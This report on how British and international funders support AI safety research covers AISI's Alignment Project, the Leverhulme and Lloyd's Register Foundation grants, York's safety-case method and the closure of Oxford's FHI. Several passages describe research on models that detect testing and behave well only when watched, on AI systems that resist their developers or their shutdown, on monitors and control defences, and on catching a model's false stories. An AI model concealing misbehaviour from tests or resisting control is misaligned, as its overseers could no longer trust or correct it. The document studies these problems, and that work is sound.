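Much of the research is theoretical. Ben Van Roy at Stanford is building a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned AI system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Researchers have many examples of small models misbehaving in experiments but little theory for predicting which of these faults will get worse in larger models. A good mathematical model could help with that, though it would have to simplify training greatly. John Duchi leads a related Stanford project on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

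Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's connections during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves a little like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and it is hard to predict which valley it will stop in. Silverstein and a colleague designed a method in which the ball keeps its energy, so the places it visits follow a known probability distribution. If this works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from solutions that look good but are misaligned. The project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes the method faster, which would interest any company that trains models, even if safety is not a priority.

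Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to AI systems. Economists have long studied how to set rules so that people with private information do better by telling the truth. Unlike people, AI systems have designers who can make them forget. An overseer could question a model, erase the conversation and ask again to see whether a false story stays the same. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern also won a grant for economic theory, on trust and misalignment between people and AI (TSE, 2026).

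In a more experimental project, three group leaders at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, are studying "test awareness", a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests would make most safety testing unreliable. The team plans to publish measurement tools, data and ways to reduce the effect. The British government's grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). At British postdoctoral rates that would cost about £600,000 before overheads, so this is probably one of the larger awards.

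All of these researchers work outside Britain. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects are in eight countries but gives no figure for British universities. The three projects AISI described in its own announcement are all North American.

### The second round that did not open

In February 2026, AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer. AISI repeated this on the fund's website in March. By August, AISI had replaced that notice with a statement that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

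AISI gave no reason. The money may have run out. If the first round used the whole £27 million, a second round would have needed new pledges.

Another possible explanation for the missing round is that AISI had lost the people who ran the fund. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to California and start a non-profit for alignment research. In June 2026 he and other members of AISI's alignment team announced the new body, now called Resolution, and said their team had run the Alignment Project. A round that gives 100 shortlisted teams an adviser each is hard to run without experienced alignment researchers. The timing fits, but neither AISI nor Resolution linked the departures to the missing round.

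Little has replaced the Alignment Project. In May 2026, AISI's grants page described only the institute's two earlier schemes, both of which had closed. UKRI's explainable AI pilot, which opened in August, would suit some of the same researchers, but not economists or theorists whose work does not explain how AI systems behave. Resolution also plans to fund outside researchers from a "small regranting budget" within a $160 million philanthropic grant (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*).

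The effect on a university depends on how close its team was to winning. Suppose a department heard about the summer round in February and kept a postdoctoral researcher on until decisions in November. At £5,000 a month, this would cost £45,000. At a success rate of 7.5 per cent, departments that did this would spend £600,000 for every grant they won, more than the average grant. No sensible finance office would agree to that, so for most applicants the promise of a second round was never a good reason to hire or keep anyone.

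The 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded had already spent weeks improving their proposals with an adviser, and AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for later rounds. If these teams reached the shortlist again and had the same 59 per cent chance of winning, waiting would cost about £76,000 per grant won. A department might reasonably have paid that, but by August it would have spent most of the money, and the researcher would have lost six months that could have gone into looking for another job.

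A project that started in March 2026 with one year of funding ends in February 2027, so a researcher employed only for that year has to start looking for another post by autumn 2026. Without a second round, a successful team can't show its university where the next year's money might come from.

AISI could have avoided some of this by spending more slowly. Three yearly rounds of £9 million would each have funded 20 average projects, and universities could have planned for them. But 40 of the 60 projects would have started a year or two later, a serious delay to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. Even so, AISI could at least have waited to announce a second round until it had the money and staff for one.

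### Whether company money compromises the fund

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have an interest in which safety problems receive attention. A company might prefer research that improves its products to research that gives governments a reason to restrict them. AISI already relies on the companies for early access to the models it tests, and their donations make it more dependent on them.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can afford. At the average award, £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. The dates support OpenAI's account, since AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the money.

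The fund's rules are weaker than OpenAI's promise because they let every backer apply its own criteria, so a company could decline to pay for a proposal it disliked. AISI also leaves limits on publication to be settled case by case, depending on the funder, and warns that projects backed by venture capital may involve commercially sensitive information. A university should ask which funder it will get before accepting a grant, since the money is of little use to an academic who can't publish.

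One of the fund's advisers also has a possible conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, sits on its expert advisory board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 awards. LawZero is designing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as few aims of its own as possible, checks them. According to its rules, AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's research focus. AISI would still have done better to explain, when it announced the award, how it handled LawZero's application.

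OpenAI justifies its funding much as economists justify public research. It argues that companies are best placed to do work that needs the newest models and huge amounts of computing, while outsiders can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. Those theories would matter most if current methods stopped working. Irving, who previously worked at DeepMind, came to a similar view. He had thought that most useful safety research belonged inside AI companies, but later called this "a bad take". In his experience, their safety teams settle on a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

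He also gives an example of research that began before it had a user. When AISI started work on controlling AI systems that might resist their developers, no company had defences against such systems, so AISI's researchers had to simulate the defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since put monitors of this kind into use. This shows that such research can become practical within about two years, though it doesn't prove that AISI's work caused the change.

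If outsiders do theory and companies study the largest models, the companies are left to judge their own products. The fund does support some work that could embarrass them. The British government paid for the Tübingen team's grant to study whether leading models recognise when they are being tested. If the team finds that they often do, the safety results that companies publish will look less reliable.

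Company money poses little risk in a project on the mathematics of training, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who paid for it. A reasonable rule would be to use public money for research that tests the corporate donors' own models or safety claims. AISI did not say which backer paid for each project when it announced the awards. If it published this information, outsiders could see whether certain subjects received no company money.

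Refusing the companies' money would also have a drawback. A joint fund partly solves the problem Richard Nelson described, because rivals split the cost of results they can all use. A compulsory levy on AI companies would do the same without letting donors choose, but it would need legislation, whereas the fund already exists.

### Whether Britain should pay for research abroad

Unlike the systemic grants, the Alignment Project does not require the project leader to be in the UK, and at least seven of its 60 awards went to foreign institutions.

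The fund should support the best research it can find, whether in Britain or in Tübingen, because a published safety method protects people in Britain equally well wherever its inventors live. Ministers justify the fund by saying that alignment research makes people trust AI, which then spreads faster through British hospitals and businesses. That is a reason to want the research done, but it doesn't explain why Britain should pay for it abroad. Few people anywhere work on alignment theory, and a national competition would almost certainly have excluded most of the 466 institutions that applied, since Britain has fewer than 200 universities.

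Pooling also weakens the objection that Britain would be paying for work that mostly benefits other countries, because some of those countries share the cost. Canada and Australia have joined this fund. OpenAI and Amazon together promised up to £10.6 million in money and computing, enough for 23 projects of average cost. Foreign contributions may therefore exceed what British taxpayers spend on foreign grants, but the government has not published the figures needed to check.

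The skills-base argument, however, favours funding researchers in Britain. Five researchers in Tübingen will train German students and advise German officials. The earlier estimate for the King's and Imperial doctoral centre, which used invented retention rates, was £300,000 for each specialist who stayed in British safety work. If a grant to a British university keeps one such person in the country, a foreign proposal is the better choice only if its research is expected to be worth at least £300,000 more to Britain. A theorist's rare idea might well be worth that much more, but routine experiments that a group in Bristol or Edinburgh could do equally well would not be.

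UKRI could reserve its share of the fund for British universities, because it has a particular duty to them and the fund's rules already let each backer apply its own criteria. AISI and the foreign backers could still fund the best proposals from anywhere. Spending the money in Britain doesn't guarantee that the skills stay there, since several members of AISI's alignment team left for an organisation based mainly in Berkeley.

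## The Leverhulme Trust and Lloyd's Register Foundation

Two long-established British charities have funded university work on AI for longer than most government schemes have. The Leverhulme Trust gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a centre on the future of AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation has funded work at York on the safety of autonomous systems since 2017 and plans to continue until 2028. Both charities get their money mainly from assets they own, so they don't have to raise it from the public or wait for a government spending review.

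### A competition for unusual ideas

The soap manufacturer William Lever left shares in his company, now part of Unilever, to create the Leverhulme Trust in 1925. The trust funds research in almost any subject except medicine. In December 2014 it announced a competition for new research centres, each of which would receive up to £10 million over ten years. It asked for "disruptive thinking" that might establish or reshape a field, and for centres with no equivalent anywhere in the world.

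Each university could lead only one bid. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a research manager's account of the competition, reports that ten teams at one university competed to lead its bid. The manager phoned the trust to ask what "disruptive thinking" meant, and its staff were surprised that the term needed explaining.

These rules helped a field as small as research on the long-term future of AI. A panel ranking ordinary grant proposals might have marked down a bid because so few people worked on the subject, but the trust wanted a centre that nobody else had. It chose four centres, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. One was the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led by Huw Price, who gave evidence to MPs a few months later.

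Staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk developed the proposal. Its executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (2015) that Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial and Stuart Russell at Berkeley would lead the partner groups. He expected about ten postdoctoral posts and hoped ten years of funding would let talented people build lasting careers in the field. The new centre opened in October 2016 and planned to start most research posts in April 2017, more than two years after the trust announced the competition.

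The grant averages £1 million a year, only slightly more than a single Turing AI Global Fellowship can pay. Spread over four universities, it could support a community of researchers but not a large laboratory.

### How much of the Cambridge work was technical

Price described ten projects in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. His examples of strongly technical work were aligning AI with human values and making machine learning fair, trustworthy and interpretable. Other projects dealt with AI and democracy, or with the stories people tell about AI.

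Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists six of the opening projects. Under the rule applied earlier to TAS and Responsible AI UK, the value alignment project clearly counts as technical safety research. "Kinds of intelligence", which compares the abilities of different minds and machines, is borderline. The projects on autonomous weapons, policy, and whether AI systems could be persons do not count.

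Across both lists, two or three of the ten projects were technical. If all ten received equal shares, technical safety research got £2 million to £3 million over the decade. The proportion of technical projects was close to that at Responsible AI UK, although the Cambridge centre was more willing to study machines that did not yet exist.

### Paying for the centre after Leverhulme

The Leverhulme Trust would not normally give a centre a follow-on grant, according to the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*. It encouraged centres to find other funders while its own grant was still running.

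The Cambridge centre has received funding from several organisations. The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for research on how different cultures imagine AI, according to the University of Cambridge, and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator supports a programme with Bonn on just and sustainable uses of AI. The University of Cambridge's *Research Software Engineer (Open Philanthropy)* lists the American philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, the consultancy Accenture, the OECD and the American defence agency DARPA among the funders of the Kinds of Intelligence team.

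That team now works on measuring what AI systems can do. The advert was for an engineer to build a secure environment in which AI agents could attempt tasks adapted from university courses and industry. The post was for one day a week until 30 September 2026 and, at the advertised salary, paid about £8,000 to £11,000 a year.

The centre's permanent jobs have a different source of support. In early 2025 Cambridge advertised a permanent post in AI and ethical design, citing student demand and plans to expand the centre's master's courses. The advert, *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*, listed knowledge of specific AI systems as desirable but not essential. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, which has housed the centre since 2023, later announced that Dorian Peters had taken this post and Lucius Caviola another, in the social science of AI.

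By October 2026, ten years after the centre's launch, teaching had made it more secure, but mainly in ethics and social science. Its technical work relied more on short grants because its master's courses are in AI ethics, not machine learning. A university that wants technical safety research to continue after a charity's grant ends probably needs to create a lectureship in a computer science or engineering department, where students also want to learn the subject.

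### From ship inspection to machine learning

Lloyd's Register began in 1760, when customers of Lloyd's coffee house in London set up a society to inspect and grade merchant ships. Insurers could not examine every hull, so they needed an expert judgement from someone other than the shipowner. Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that now owns the company, supports research and education to make the world safer.

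A buyer of an autonomous system has much the same problem as those insurers. The maker says it is safe, but the buyer can't easily check. According to the University of York, a 2016 review for the Foundation identified assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from robots and autonomous systems. The Foundation's chief executive told Seatrade Maritime that these systems would have a big impact on the sectors the Foundation serves. Rolls-Royce Marine, which was developing autonomous ships, welcomed the programme.

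University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* describes a £12 million programme that the Foundation and the university jointly funded from 2018 to 2023. York also passed money on to others, including more than £1.2 million in 2019 for five projects in fields such as driving, social care and manufacturing (University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019)). By the end, the programme had supported 26 demonstration projects, published 169 papers and trained more than 1,000 people.

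Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in April 2024 as a £10 million partnership. It focuses on checking systems after release, designing autonomous systems around people, and governance.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* puts the grant at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. The Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* puts funding for the first programme at £10 million. If both figures count only the Foundation's own money, it has provided about £3.9 million of the newer centre's £10 million, and York and other partners would be paying for most of that centre.

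### Making the case that a system is safe

The York work's main technical product is a method for writing safety cases for machine learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim, such as "this ferry will not hit small boats in the harbour", and divides it into smaller claims until a test, proof or inspection can support each one.

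British industry was already familiar with safety cases. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required offshore operators to submit them. Each operator had to explain why its platform was safe, rather than leave inspectors to look for faults.

Traditional safety cases depend on engineers saying what each part of a system should do, but a neural network learns from examples, so nobody writes down its rules. York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), published in 2021, therefore calls for evidence of how a team built the network as well as how it performs. Radu Calinescu, who co-wrote AMLAS, also worked on TAS, Responsible AI UK and Safeguarded AI.

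### An example: the harbour ferry

Imagine a small driverless ferry with a neural network that looks for kayaks in its camera images. AMLAS divides the work into six stages:

1. Scope: the team states where and how the ferry will use the network. Here that means daylight crossings at no more than 3 metres a second, in sun or rain but not in fog.
2. Requirements: the team works out what the network must do to keep the ferry safe.
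3. Data: the team collects images that cover the stated conditions, including glare, rain and unusual boats, and checks the labels.
4. Learning: developers train the network and record why they chose its design.
5. Verification: testers use images the developers have never seen.
6. Deployment: engineers check that the network works on the real ferry, with its own cameras, computers and backup systems.

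For the second stage, suppose the ferry takes 20 seconds and 30 metres to stop. A kayak moving towards it at 2 metres a second covers another 40 metres in that time. The network must detect the kayak at least 70 metres away, and the team might require 100 metres to leave a margin.

The team also decides that the network may miss no more than one kayak in 1,000. If it missed exactly that share, its chance of missing none in *n* separate encounters would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3,000, so 3,000 encounters without a miss would give the team 95 per cent confidence that the network meets the requirement. If it missed one, they would need about 4,700 encounters in total. A thousand pictures of the same kayak would not count as 1,000 encounters, because glare that hides it in one picture will probably hide it in the next.

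If the ferry meets 20 kayaks a year on a collision course, a miss rate of one in 1,000 means one missed kayak every 50 years on average. A radar that independently detects 90% of the missed kayaks would extend that to 500 years. The safety case would need evidence that the radar and camera rarely fail together, as they might in heavy rain. A regulator would still have to decide whether one failure in 500 years was acceptable.

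Unlike the proofs in Safeguarded AI's original plan, this argument does not need a mathematical model of the whole harbour. A proof can be one piece of evidence in it, alongside tests and operating rules. But its conclusion is weaker and covers only the stated use. Running the ferry at night would require new data, new tests and a revised case.

### Where the method is in use, and where it struggles

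The York method has had some influence outside the university. Researchers in Sweden followed AMLAS to write a full safety case for a car's emergency braking system, though they tested it only in simulation. York counts 14 contributions to research, regulatory and standards publications from the first programme. The Foundation reports that the centre's experts contributed to a draft British standard for checking AI in healthcare, and that people around the world have accessed its guidance. Access to the guidance is much weaker evidence of adoption than use of it, and a regulator requiring it would be stronger evidence than either.

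Safety cases can also make people overconfident. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The official review found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Someone paid to argue that a system is safe has little reason to look for evidence that it isn't, so a good safety case needs an independent critic.

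The process is harder to apply to general-purpose language models than to ferries because developers cannot list every use in the first stage, which weakens every later stage. With a language model, unlike a kayak detector, verification could also mislead testers if the model had the test awareness that the Tübingen team is studying.

The York centre has since published a broader approach, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, it covers the whole system, including the technology and the people and organisations around it. That should help a hospital decide whether its doctors can use an AI tool safely. The approach still requires reliable evidence about the model itself.

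### What the terms mean for academics

| | Cambridge | York |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's grant | £10 million | £13.9 million |
| Period | Ten years from 2016 | 2017–2028, covering two programmes |
| Who chose the subject | The applicants | The Foundation, following its review |
| What the university adds | Overheads, offices and much of the professors' time | Part of the programme's budget |
| After the first programme | No follow-on grant under the trust's usual rules | A second programme |

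The Leverhulme Trust gives researchers more freedom, but its grants are expensive for universities to accept. Under the 2018 terms, at least three-quarters of a grant had to be spent on research staff, PhD students and replacement teaching, and the trust paid no overheads. If direct costs are 60 per cent of the full economic cost, as in the earlier example of a charity grant, a centre with a £10 million grant would cost £16.7 million. The university would have to find the other £6.7 million, compared with £2.5 million for an EPSRC award of the same size, although government support for charity-funded research would offset some of the gap.

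The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) tells departments what to expect if the trust keeps its earlier rules. Centre leaders can have up to a third of their time funded for three years, but directors will need to work on the centre for all ten years. Other senior researchers must give their time free. Glasgow also suggests universities offer one PhD place for every £1 million of the grant. At UKRI's recent cost of about £125,000 per studentship, ten places would add about £1.25 million to the cost.

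York's arrangement gives academics less freedom to change what they study, since the Foundation wants results that industry and regulators can use. But their work has attracted other funders. UKRI awarded the York team the doctoral centre SAINTS, and University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024) reports a £2 million gift for scholarships from Irwin and Joan Jacobs. The Foundation was also a major partner in a £45 million building for research on safe autonomy.

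DNV, a Norwegian company that competes with Lloyd's Register in ship inspection, has joined York in a project on autonomous ships that supports two PhD students (DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*). The Foundation's money is therefore producing knowledge that helps its own company's rival, which is appropriate for a charity. But DNV's interest is also another sign of commercial demand, and it suggests that industry would have paid for some of this work anyway.

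### Whether an endowment buys patience

An endowed charity can commit money for ten years without ministers' approval, regardless of elections or the industrial strategy. The Cambridge centre kept its funder while the government replaced its AI plans several times, and the Kinds of Intelligence team could begin before language models became the main systems to evaluate. AISI's one-year grants could not have supported the team through that change.

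Public funders can make long commitments too. The doctoral centre at King's and Imperial runs for about eight years from its first intake to its last graduates, and EPSRC's new AI laboratories could run for six. But a council has to defend its choices within budgets and priorities that ministers set, while a charity's trustees answer mainly to its legal purposes. This protects unfashionable subjects but gives outsiders little power to correct a bad choice.

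An endowment also does not guarantee long-term funding. The Leverhulme Trust normally stops funding after ten years, however well the work is going. Lloyd's Register Foundation made a shorter first commitment but renewed it. Ten certain years are probably more useful to a researcher choosing a career than six with a chance of renewal, but a funder willing to renew may be better for a field that needs 20 years.

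The Cambridge and York grants are weak evidence that endowed charities will wait years for technical results. The Leverhulme Trust was willing to wait, but most of the work it funded at Cambridge was not technical. Lloyd's Register Foundation did fund technical work, on problems that shipowners, hospitals and carmakers already had. Neither charity spent £10 million on something like a mathematical theory of alignment that might have had no use until 2035.

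The Leverhulme Trust's maximum grant was £10 million in 2014 and still £10 million in its 2025 competition. Prices had risen by well over a third in that time, so the maximum was worth more than a quarter less in real terms.

### The next Leverhulme competition

The trust has continued to fund AI research, though not mainly on safety. In 2025 it gave £10 million over ten years to a centre at Durham to study questions such as how AI is changing images and language (Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025)). That funding round favoured bids led by the arts, humanities and social sciences. UKRI has since offered each of the 2025 centres up to nine PhD places in the arts and humanities.

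The next round opens in February 2027 and will have no such restriction, according to the University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, so a centre for alignment theory could apply. If the 2018 limits still hold, it could spend up to £250,000 a year on everything other than research staff and students. Spending all of that on computing would buy only about 83,000 hours on a modern AI processor at £3 an hour, so the scheme suits theorists better than researchers who train large models.

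Applicants would also have to win selection by their own university first. The University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) requires each proposal to involve at least three of its four faculties and school, which would be difficult for a group of mathematicians and computer scientists. Bath planned to choose its team in December 2026, and Glasgow stopped accepting internal applications on 3 December. At either university, a safety group that waits for the trust to open the competition will be too late to lead a bid.

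## The Future of Humanity Institute and donors concerned with extreme risks

The Leverhulme Trust and Lloyd's Register Foundation fund AI research as part of much wider programmes. A newer group of donors, many of them technology entrepreneurs, fund it because they fear existential risks, meaning dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. For years their best-known British recipient was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in April 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

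### From £1.3 million to £13.3 million

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years' money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who was giving Oxford more than £70 million in all. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives an insider's account of what followed, including the main grants:

| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through the Oxford school he financed | £1.3 million |
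| 2012–2014 | The same school's programme on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| About 2015 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The first four rows come to about £4.2 million, or roughly £400,000 a year. In its early years FHI had only three paid researchers besides its director, and it took on some work mainly to pay the bills. An EU grant paid for research on the ethics of human enhancement. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers were creating a shared risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg calls that project useful but "not a natural fit".

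AI safety became a main subject at FHI only around 2011, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing outgrew the rest. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, and much larger grants followed.

The new money came from fewer places. One way to measure this is to square each funder's share of the total, add the squares and divide one by the result, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. Up to 2016, Martin's school provided 60 per cent, and Amlin and private donors 20 per cent each:

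1 / (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 2.3

Open Philanthropy's two grants made up about 84 per cent of the money from the four later grants, for which the same calculation gives 1.4. FHI had more money than ever before and was closer to having a single funder.

### What the 2015 grants paid for

The Future of Life Institute funded its 2015 competition with money from Elon Musk, who had pledged $10 million, and from Open Philanthropy, an American funder. It recommended $1.5 million for a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence under Bostrom, more than a fifth of the roughly $7 million available. The centre was meant to link Oxford and Cambridge and study policy, so the largest award to FHI was not for technical safety research.

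One of the smaller awards went to Owain Evans at Oxford, who wanted AI systems to learn what people value by watching what they do. Existing methods assumed that people act in the best way for their goals. A program built on that assumption would infer that someone who keeps putting off a tax return would rather pay the fine. Evans planned to build procrastination and similar habits into the mathematics, then compare the program's conclusions with what people said about themselves.

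Owen Cotton-Barratt won a grant to model how much safety money should go to distant problems, a year before he argued to MPs for starting early. His proposal acknowledged an argument for favouring near-term problems, which is that work on them has to happen now or not at all, while more people will be available to work on long-term problems later. But he also thought that people are naturally better at questions close at hand, which would leave the distant ones neglected.

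These projects could last up to three years, which was long enough to hire a postdoctoral researcher. The AI Security Institute's one-year grants a decade later were often too short for that.

### Money that the institute could not spend

Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI grew to about 40 people and started a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship scheme for doctoral students. But the university employed FHI's staff and held its grants, and FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which had to approve its appointments.

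According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to make senior appointments outside philosophy and could rarely hire people without a conventional academic record. Both restrictions are awkward for an AI safety group, which needs computer scientists and often wants people from industry. Pay had to fit Oxford's scales however much the donor offered.

Accepting money was slow too. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, staff counted 308 emails before they could spend it. At five minutes an email, that is more than three working days.

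In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that the faculty sometimes allowed exceptions, but that staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level by June 2022. FHI had always preferred contracts of two or three years because the university made it very hard to dismiss anyone. These short contracts made it very vulnerable to a freeze. If 40 people have contracts of two and a half years with evenly spread end dates, and nobody is renewed or replaced, 16 leave in the first year and all have left after two and a half years.

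The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, was offered philanthropic money to extend his Covid-19 forecasts to the whole world. He needed outside software engineers, and the university found the arrangement too difficult to accept.

### Two accounts of the closure

Oxford has said very little about why it closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It told Ough in a statement that it regularly reviews "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review. It recognised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within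 the faculty, which decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

Some former staff described the freeze to Ough as an attempt to throttle their work. Others thought FHI brought much of the trouble on itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI before moving to Cambridge, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" on administrative matters. He found that a monthly meeting with the faculty's head of administration solved most problems, because nearly everything FHI wanted was possible if somebody followed the right process. In his 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in those relations or reorganise itself well as it grew.

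In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996 that contained racist remarks, along with an apology. The university suspended and investigated him, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. According to Bostrom, it also said that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The affair can't have won FHI support, but it can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a person whom reviewers had consulted about FHI's future before the affair commented that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" by then.

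The faculty has not explained its position, but the position is understandable. It mainly teaches and researches philosophy, and it had become responsible for FHI, which was larger than the faculty and whose members were mostly not philosophers. The faculty had to handle every visa, contract and travel risk assessment. As with other charitable grants, a bigger award could mean more unpaid work for the host. The faculty also judged research by papers in leading philosophy journals, while FHI cared more about ideas that might be useful outside academia.

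FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give FHI more independence, and staff told Ough that this went down badly. A university has good reason to resist a donor who wants a say in how it governs a department, even if the donor's complaint is fair. FHI's senior staff also discussed moving to the physics department, joining a college or leaving Oxford, though many of them valued the Oxford name. None of these plans succeeded.

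Better relations with its faculty might not have saved the Future of Humanity Institute. The Global Priorities Institute, a second Oxford centre with similar interests, published in conventional philosophy and economics journals, and Ough wrote in 2024 that it seemed to have coped with the same faculty. It started in 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. It closed in July 2025. It has published a history of its work but no reason for the closure, so it is impossible to tell whether the main cause was money, the university or its own choice.

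Some of its philosophers had worked on alignment. Elliott Thornley studied how to design an AI agent that would not resist being switched off. His agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It will try to do well in the next hour, but it has no preference between running for one hour and two, so it has no reason to use resources to delay its shutdown. He and his co-authors also tested the idea by training small agents. This research needed a philosopher's knowledge of incomplete preferences more than a laboratory, and it is hard to see which EPSRC panel would have recognised it.

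### Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Cambridge professors Huw Price and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012 with Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a post from the following year, they announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding. Tallinn's first donation paid for lectures, workshops and part of a manager's time, much of it spent applying for other grants.

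The Templeton World Charity Foundation, based in the Bahamas, funded a first project from October 2015 to September 2018 and a second from December 2019 to November 2022. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* puts the second at $1,606,435. A centre with no other backer would have lost most of its staff in the 14 months between the two projects.

CSER also received a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that Trinity College set up to support research at Cambridge, and private donors matched it. CSER's *Fundraising Success* names ten supporters whose money would fund it from 2019 to 2024, including an investment company and an environmental foundation. CSER could ask more people for money because it also studies climate change, pandemics and volcanoes, but this breadth also means that little of the total went to technical AI safety.

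The director's post at CSER shows how a centre can use temporary money to secure longer-term funding. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) describes a $1 million grant that let CSER offer a five-year contract for the job. The historian Matthew Connelly took it in July 2023 and left within two years, but before he left, he and Rees began talks with Carl Feinberg, an American software entrepreneur. Feinberg then endowed a professorship with several million dollars, according to University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*. Rees called the gift a step towards making the centre permanent.

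An endowment pays out less each year than a grant of the same size, but the payments don't end. If Open Philanthropy had given FHI its £13.3 million as an endowment, and the university had spent 4 per cent of it a year, FHI would have had £532,000 a year indefinitely. That is more than FHI's average annual income in its first decade. After overheads, it would have paid for only four or five postdoctoral researchers, and FHI would still have needed the faculty's permission to hire them.

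CSER remains open under a new director, S.M. Amadae, and has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since November 2023. It planned to admit the first students to a master's course on global risk in October 2025. The two lectureships it advertised to run the course were fixed-term, so the endowed chair did not make the whole centre secure. In April 2026 it was recruiting for a UKRI-funded project to make research easier for civil servants to use (University of Cambridge, *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)*, 2026). CSER has survived by teaching, advising governments and finding varied donors. A group that did only alignment theory could copy its range of donors more easily than its teaching or government advice.

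### How the donors reach academics now

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it opened a call for technical AI safety research with about $40 million (£32 million) to spend over five months, more than the Alignment Project's whole fund. Applicants anywhere could start with a 300-word summary, and it aimed to reply within two weeks. The areas it listed included several that companies might prefer not to study, such as models that behave well only while someone is watching.

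Cambridge's Kinds of Intelligence team is one British group funded by Coefficient Giving, which also supports researchers indirectly through organisations such as Resolution. The drawback of the indirect route for British academics is that the intermediary may know few people outside its own circle.

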